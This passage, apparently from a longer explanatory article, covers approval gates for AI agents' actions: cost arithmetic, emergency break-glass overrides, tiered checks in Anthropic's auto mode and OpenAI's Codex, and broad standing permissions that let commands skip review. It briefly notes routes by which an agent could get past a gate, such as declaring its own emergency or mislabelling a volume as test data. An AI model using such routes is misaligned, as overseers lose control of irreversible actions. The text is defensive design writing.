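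Suppose an outage costs a company $1,000 a minute, and an agent proposes to restore the database from last night's copy. The restore has a 5% chance of destroying $500,000 worth of today's orders. Waiting ten minutes for an approver costs $9,500 on average. The wait is worthwhile if the approver detects 89% of such mistakes, which prevents $22,250 of expected loss, but not if the approver detects only 13.6%, which prevents $3,400. Even an emergency is no reason to skip a check that takes 53 milliseconds, because the added downtime costs less than a dollar.

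During an attack, the agent may be able to choose between a reversible response and an irreversible one. If an intruder is copying customer files, nobody can take back the copies that have already left. Disconnecting the server stops the copying, and the company can reconnect it later. Wiping the server would also stop the copying but destroy evidence and perhaps data. A gate can allow the disconnection immediately and hold the wipe for approval. The permission to disconnect still needs limits, because an attacker who could fake an alarm might exploit that permission to shut the company down.

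In some emergencies, every choice is irreversible. Suppose a doctor treating an unconscious patient asks a hospital's agent for records they normally can't see. Nobody can undo the disclosure, but the patient could die from a drug allergy the doctor doesn't know about. The gate should release the allergy list at once and keep the rest of the record closed unless the doctor needs it.

Wang's signed passes are of limited use here because each one covers an exact action that somebody must know in advance. A company can instead write a narrow emergency mandate, such as "disconnect any server in this group for up to one hour if the intrusion detector raises an alarm".

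### Emergency overrides

No company can foresee every emergency, so a strict gate also needs an override, which engineers call a break-glass procedure after the glass over a fire alarm. According to lecture slides from UT Austin, the override should have stronger identity checks and logging than the normal route, with a review afterwards, and a program should never treat an operator's absence as permission.

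An agent should not be able to declare an emergency itself, because the gate would then rely on the agent's stated reason. A named person should override the gate for one action or a short period, and the gate should immediately notify the owner of the affected data. Checks that take milliseconds, such as confirming that the request names the right volume, can stay on during the override.

The override can become the normal route, as it did at the Norwegian hospital where staff used it for 54% of the patients whose records they viewed. This is likely whenever the override is quicker than the ordinary procedure and nobody has time to review its use. The reviews therefore have to be few enough to be thorough. If staff keep overriding the gate for the same task, the company should change the ordinary rule to cover that task.

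The review also shouldn't punish people for reasonable decisions that turned out badly, or they will hesitate in the next real emergency.

### Matching the check to the stakes

Since most tool calls need no check and a few need several, practical designs sort actions into tiers. Anthropic's auto mode lets the agent read and search without review, and also make edits inside the project, which the user can examine and reverse later. The classifier reviews shell commands, web requests and most other actions.

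The top tier of checking can be a person. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when he works on live systems and verifies each tool call himself, because he weighs the time saved against how catastrophic a mistake could be.

The lowest tier in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, is a sandbox, an isolated area where the agent can work freely. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person under manual approval. Instead, a second model reviewed them and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

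Sandboxes and project folders are convenient boundaries because software can recognise them, but they don't follow the size of the possible loss exactly. For the company with volume 17, the tiers might look like this:

| Action | What the gate requires |
|---|---|
| Listing the volumes | Nothing |
| Deleting a volume that the provider keeps for 13 months | A valid mandate, which fixed rules can check in milliseconds |
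| Immediately erasing a volume that its owner has marked as test data | An order naming the volume, and a check that the owner's label is still in place |
| Immediately erasing any other volume | The same kind of order, proof that a restorable copy exists elsewhere, and the owner's approval |
| Disconnecting a server during an attack | An emergency mandate, with a human review afterwards |

The checks that take the least effort should come first, so that nobody in the finance department has to read a request that names the wrong volume. The gate must also set the tier from the provider's records, because an agent could otherwise avoid the approval by describing a volume as test data.

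Proof that a copy exists may make the owner's approval unnecessary for some volumes. But when the purpose of a deletion is to erase a customer's data, a surviving copy would defeat it, so the gate should require the customer's request instead of proof of a copy.

### Standing permissions

People who find a check annoying often give the agent a standing permission, which lets it take a whole class of actions without asking again. OpenAI says of its code review agent that "a system that is slow, noisy, or cumbersome will be bypassed", and it accepted a few more missed bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms.

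These permissions can be broad. According to Anthropic's settings data from June 2026, 5% of active Claude Code command-line users allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any command that starts a general-purpose interpreter such as Python. An interpreter rule looks narrow but permits almost anything, since a Python program can delete files, send data or start other programs. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users at OpenAI had the same Python rule, even though OpenAI's staff presumably understand the risk.

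Standing permissions reduce the share of harmful actions that a check catches. If a check detects 89% of the harmful actions that reach it, but half of all harmful actions bypass it under a standing permission, it stops only 44.5% of them. A check that detects 60% but that nobody switches off would stop more. The detection rate in the decision rule should therefore be measured on the system as people use it, counting the harmful actions that bypass the check.

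Narrow standing permissions are better than a ban, which would bring back the interruptions people created them to avoid. A rule that lets one code formatter run in one folder saves time at little risk, and an expiry date limits the damage if circumstances change. Auto mode keeps narrow rules like this but ignores rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code, so the classifier still checks the commands that could do the most damage.

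A standing permission for irreversible actions should also set a maximum loss. An operator who is tired of approving deletions could let the agent erase up to five volumes a week, provided their owners have marked them as test data. Volume 17 would not qualify, because its owner never marked it as test data.
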